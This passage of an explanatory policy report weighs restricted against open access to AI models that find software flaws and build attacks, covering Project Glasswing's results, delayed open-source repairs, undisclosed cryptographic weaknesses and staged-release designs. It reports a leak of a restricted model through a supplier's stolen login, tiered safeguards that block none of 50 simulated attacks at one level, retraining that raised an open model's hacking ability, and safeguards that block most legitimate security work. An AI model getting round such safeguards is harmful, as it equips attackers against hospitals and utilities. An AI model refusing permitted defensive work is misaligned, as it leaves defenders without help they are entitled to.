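Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases. They can also start preparing earlier if they can forecast which abilities are coming, and trials of how much AI helps novices can help with that. Toner suggests helping infrastructure operators improve their security, building the best models into widely used security software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not a cybersecurity expert.

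Toner and her opponents agree on more than you would expect from her title. She supports keeping the best models private for a while, and she suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation only want a delay of a year or two. They disagree about what to do as AI with a dangerous ability gets cheaper to develop. Strict nonproliferation would require ever tighter controls, while Toner would accept that the ability will spread and focus on defences.

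She warns that the buffer may be too short, for example if a new technique suddenly makes published models much better at hacking. Something similar happened in August 2026, when Z.ai used extra training to make the base of GLM-5.2 far better at hacking.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Starting with large suppliers made sense because one repair to a widely used program can protect millions of people.

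By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. In October, Anthropic reported a new total of at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and outsiders cannot check it.

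Nobody has published how many of the partners' flaws have been fixed. Anthropic does publish figures for a separate part of the work, in which it scans open-source programs itself. By 2 November, Anthropic had recorded the following:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
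| Anthropic or the firms reported it to the program's maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers released a repair | 629 |

The maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them, though some reports had not gone through the outside check and may have been wrong. A released repair also protects only the people who install it.

The security company VulnCheck puts the number of repairs at only 217, and the researcher Patrick Garrity writes in its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that this looks like "a staggering failure". *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes repairs that maintainers released without replying to the report. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws. 629 is the better estimate, but it is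 still low.

Part of the explanation is that many reports were only weeks old, because the ledger more than doubled in length between early September and early November. The larger problem is a shortage of people. Volunteers maintain much open-source software. They took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic and confirmed six as minor. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where attackers can read them too.

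Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times the number of open-source repairs in the table. Companies can tell their engineers to fix a flaw immediately, whereas Anthropic has to rely on open-source volunteers agreeing to do it.

Delay also gives other people time to find the same flaws. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and 1,670 in November. Some may be repeated entries, but Garrity thinks other people found many of these flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Those people were presumably defenders, since they reported the flaws, which an attacker would have kept secret.

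### Who missed out, and what they missed

The first group of partners included few organisations from power, water, healthcare or communications, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June, the company announced it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them from those industries. European Union institutions had no access at first. CEPA's opinion piece *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* attributes this to European regulation, a lack of expertise and American distrust. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would soon join.

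Even after the expansion, the project had only about 200 members. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

How much defenders without access to Mythos Preview missed depends on how much better it was than the models they could already use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding flaws and building attacks as separate skills. On an index of about 15 tests, most of which measure attack-building, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

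Mythos Preview's advantage at finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, which other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model probably helped defenders mainly by raising fewer false alarms and ranking flaws better. Both save human time, which was the scarcest resource.

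This is a fairly good argument for Anthropic's decision to restrict the model. The model's largest advance was in the skill that attackers need most, so withholding it probably hindered attackers more than it hindered the defenders who missed out. Those defenders could have done much of the searching with public models, if they had the money and staff and the models didn't refuse. However, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most cybersecurity work.

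The head start was also shorter than Anthropic expected. In June, it thought many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months. On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). The next day, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3.

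### A secret in the mathematics

Secrecy is more useful when people can protect themselves without knowing what is wrong. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages private and proves who sent them, and it relies on mathematical problems that should be too hard to solve.

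The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They judged that the public faced no immediate threat. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop such attacks.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published two attacks that Mythos Preview had helped it find. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a common cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither affected any system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought it was an ideal time for AI to become good at finding such attacks, because engineers were still choosing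 and testing new standards. Publishing an attack on a proposed method helps them reject it before anyone depends on it, but if the method is already in use, thieves may benefit before defenders do.

The weaknesses announced in December already have a remedy. Post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, rely on different mathematics that does not have these weaknesses. A bank can switch to them without learning what the researchers found, whereas a curl maintainer needs the details of a flaw to repair it. On 2 December, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the US government's call to switch faster (Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026)). Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching in several years and now aim for the first half of 2027.

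The secret may not last much longer than that. Two companies made such discoveries within months of each other, although they did not say in their statement that they found the same weaknesses. The announcement also gives other laboratories a reason to look. If five of them each had a 5% chance per month (an invented figure) of finding one of the weaknesses, the chance that at least one would succeed within six months would be 79%.

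The largest companies may finish switching encryption methods in time, but smaller organisations often have to wait for their suppliers. Switching also cannot protect messages that a spy has already recorded. The spy can keep any that used weak encryption and read them once somebody works out the attack.

### The case for wide access

Saxe (July 2026) argued in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that withholding strong models makes people less safe. He reasons that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can use AI to check it before release. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation with older methods, so he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers.

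Besides wider access to monitored closed models, Saxe wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. He accepts that some attackers would use them, but he worries more about democracies running most of their AI on models that the Chinese government could influence. He thinks the priority should be fixing ordinary weaknesses, such as outdated software, missing two-factor authentication and staff accounts with too much access. A later finding by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre strongly supports this last point: good security practice would have stopped nearly all the autumn attacks it had seen.

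Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, supports a broader strategy he calls "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues for speeding up technologies that protect people without giving a central authority more power over them. His examples include vaccines, air filters and software that engineers can prove secure. Project Glasswing fits the first part of this strategy because it helped defenders, but one company decided whom to help.

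Buterin is open to some restrictions. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he considers a temporary worldwide cut of 90% to 99% in available computing power if weaker measures, such as legal liability, prove insufficient. Like Toner's buffer, this would give society time to prepare. The cut would also apply to large developers, so it would not leave a few companies with exclusive access.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the most developed case against relying on restriction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and defended it in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that nonproliferation depends on a single barrier. If one breakthrough makes capable models cheap to train, that barrier fails everywhere at once, and the damage will be worse if governments have neglected other defences. Resilience, by which they mean society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, spreads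 defences across many organisations.

They also fear that restrictions will keep growing. A government that wants to keep a capability scarce may first restrict chips, then open-weight models, and finally what research people may publish. In the 1990s, the US government restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials eventually removed most of those limits, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. But encryption is mainly a defensive tool, so its history is weak evidence about models that build attacks.

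Their better example is fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of unusual inputs to other software to see what breaks. For years, such tools have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more because they knew their own systems better and could test them in more depth. This precedent applies better to finding flaws than to building attacks, where Mythos Preview made its clearest advance.

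Narayanan and Kapoor accept that short restrictions on access may help. They think pre-release testing could give defenders useful time and that Project Glasswing was important but insufficient.

### What access cannot fix

Firefox is a good test of Saxe's argument because Mozilla has capable engineers and had early access to Mythos Preview. Even so, GLM-5.3 could build attacks on later versions before users had received Mozilla's fixes. If half of the users who still lack a fix install it each week, one in 16 users is still exposed after four weeks. A better model helps the developer write the fix sooner, but organizations such as hospitals still have to restart their computers to install it.

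In counting defenders and their computing power, Saxe also treats them as one side with shared resources. But an attacker can choose a small water company instead of Google, and Google's chips do not protect that company unless it uses Google's products. If the company has no security staff, nobody there can act on a list of 50 flaws, whether the list comes from a restricted model or an open one.

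Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for AI-assisted security tests at schools, hospitals and power companies, and to reward people who report flaws. They concede that the US government has done little of this. These measures require legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while an official can restrict one company's model with a letter. Their policy may be better in the long run, but a government that rejects restrictions and then fails to fund these measures gets the benefits of neither.

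Resilience also depends on recovery. A company can restore locked files from a backup, but it cannot make stolen medical records private again. Temporarily restricting access is most valuable when the harm is permanent and the remedy is slow, as with a contagious disease. For attacks that exploit old software and weak passwords, funding repairs would probably help more than restricting access.

### Designs between the extremes

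Most practical proposals let some people use a dangerous ability before others. They depend on different conditions:

| Design | What it needs in order to work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Reliable checks on customers, and good security at each of them | Small organisations never apply, or an attacker steals a login |
| Staged release | A plan for what defenders will do before the next stage | Nobody uses the time, or a rival releases an equal model first |
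| Release below a tested limit | Independent tests of modified versions, and someone who can refuse a release | Later training pushes the published model past the limit |

In October, Anthropic began offering vetted security teams three levels of access. The first is for defensive work, such as analysing malware, and the second adds authorised break-in tests. The third has the fewest safeguards and is for a small number of organisations that are allowed to test safety systems. In a test with 50 simulated operations, Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for customers on the first level. On the second level it blocked none and completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. These levels let Anthropic help many defenders without giving all of them a tool for attack. But a criminal who stole a second-level account would get nearly full access to the model, and the leak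 of Mythos Preview through a supplier's login showed that such a theft is possible.

Vetting hundreds of thousands of organisations would be slow, and each new customer is another possible leak. Many small organisations could instead rely on security companies that already look after their computers. A vetted security company could use the model for a thousand clinics without giving each one a login, though someone would still have to pay for the service.

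OpenAI chose a staged release for its Astra model, announcing on 1 September that it would soon release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A closed developer can extend a stage if defenders are not ready, whereas one that plans to publish weights has to get the timing right beforehand. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Open-source maintainers took about that long to repair one serious flaw, so users had no time to install the repair before the weights came out.

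Under the third design, a developer may publish a model only if tests show it is below a fixed danger limit. Thinking Machines Lab supports something close to this. The tests would have to cover modified versions of the model, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did, and the limit would need a wide safety margin. For example, a regulator that approved any model scoring below 50% on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on browser flaws, would have approved GLM-5.2. About two months later, GLM-5.3, built on the same base, scored above 50%, and by then GLM-5.2's weights would already have been public.

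A regulator could also raise the limit as defences improve. For example, it might allow more capable open-weight models once most hospitals and power companies install urgent software fixes within a week. This would require regular inspections and would give developers who want to publish their models a reason to help pay for the fixes.
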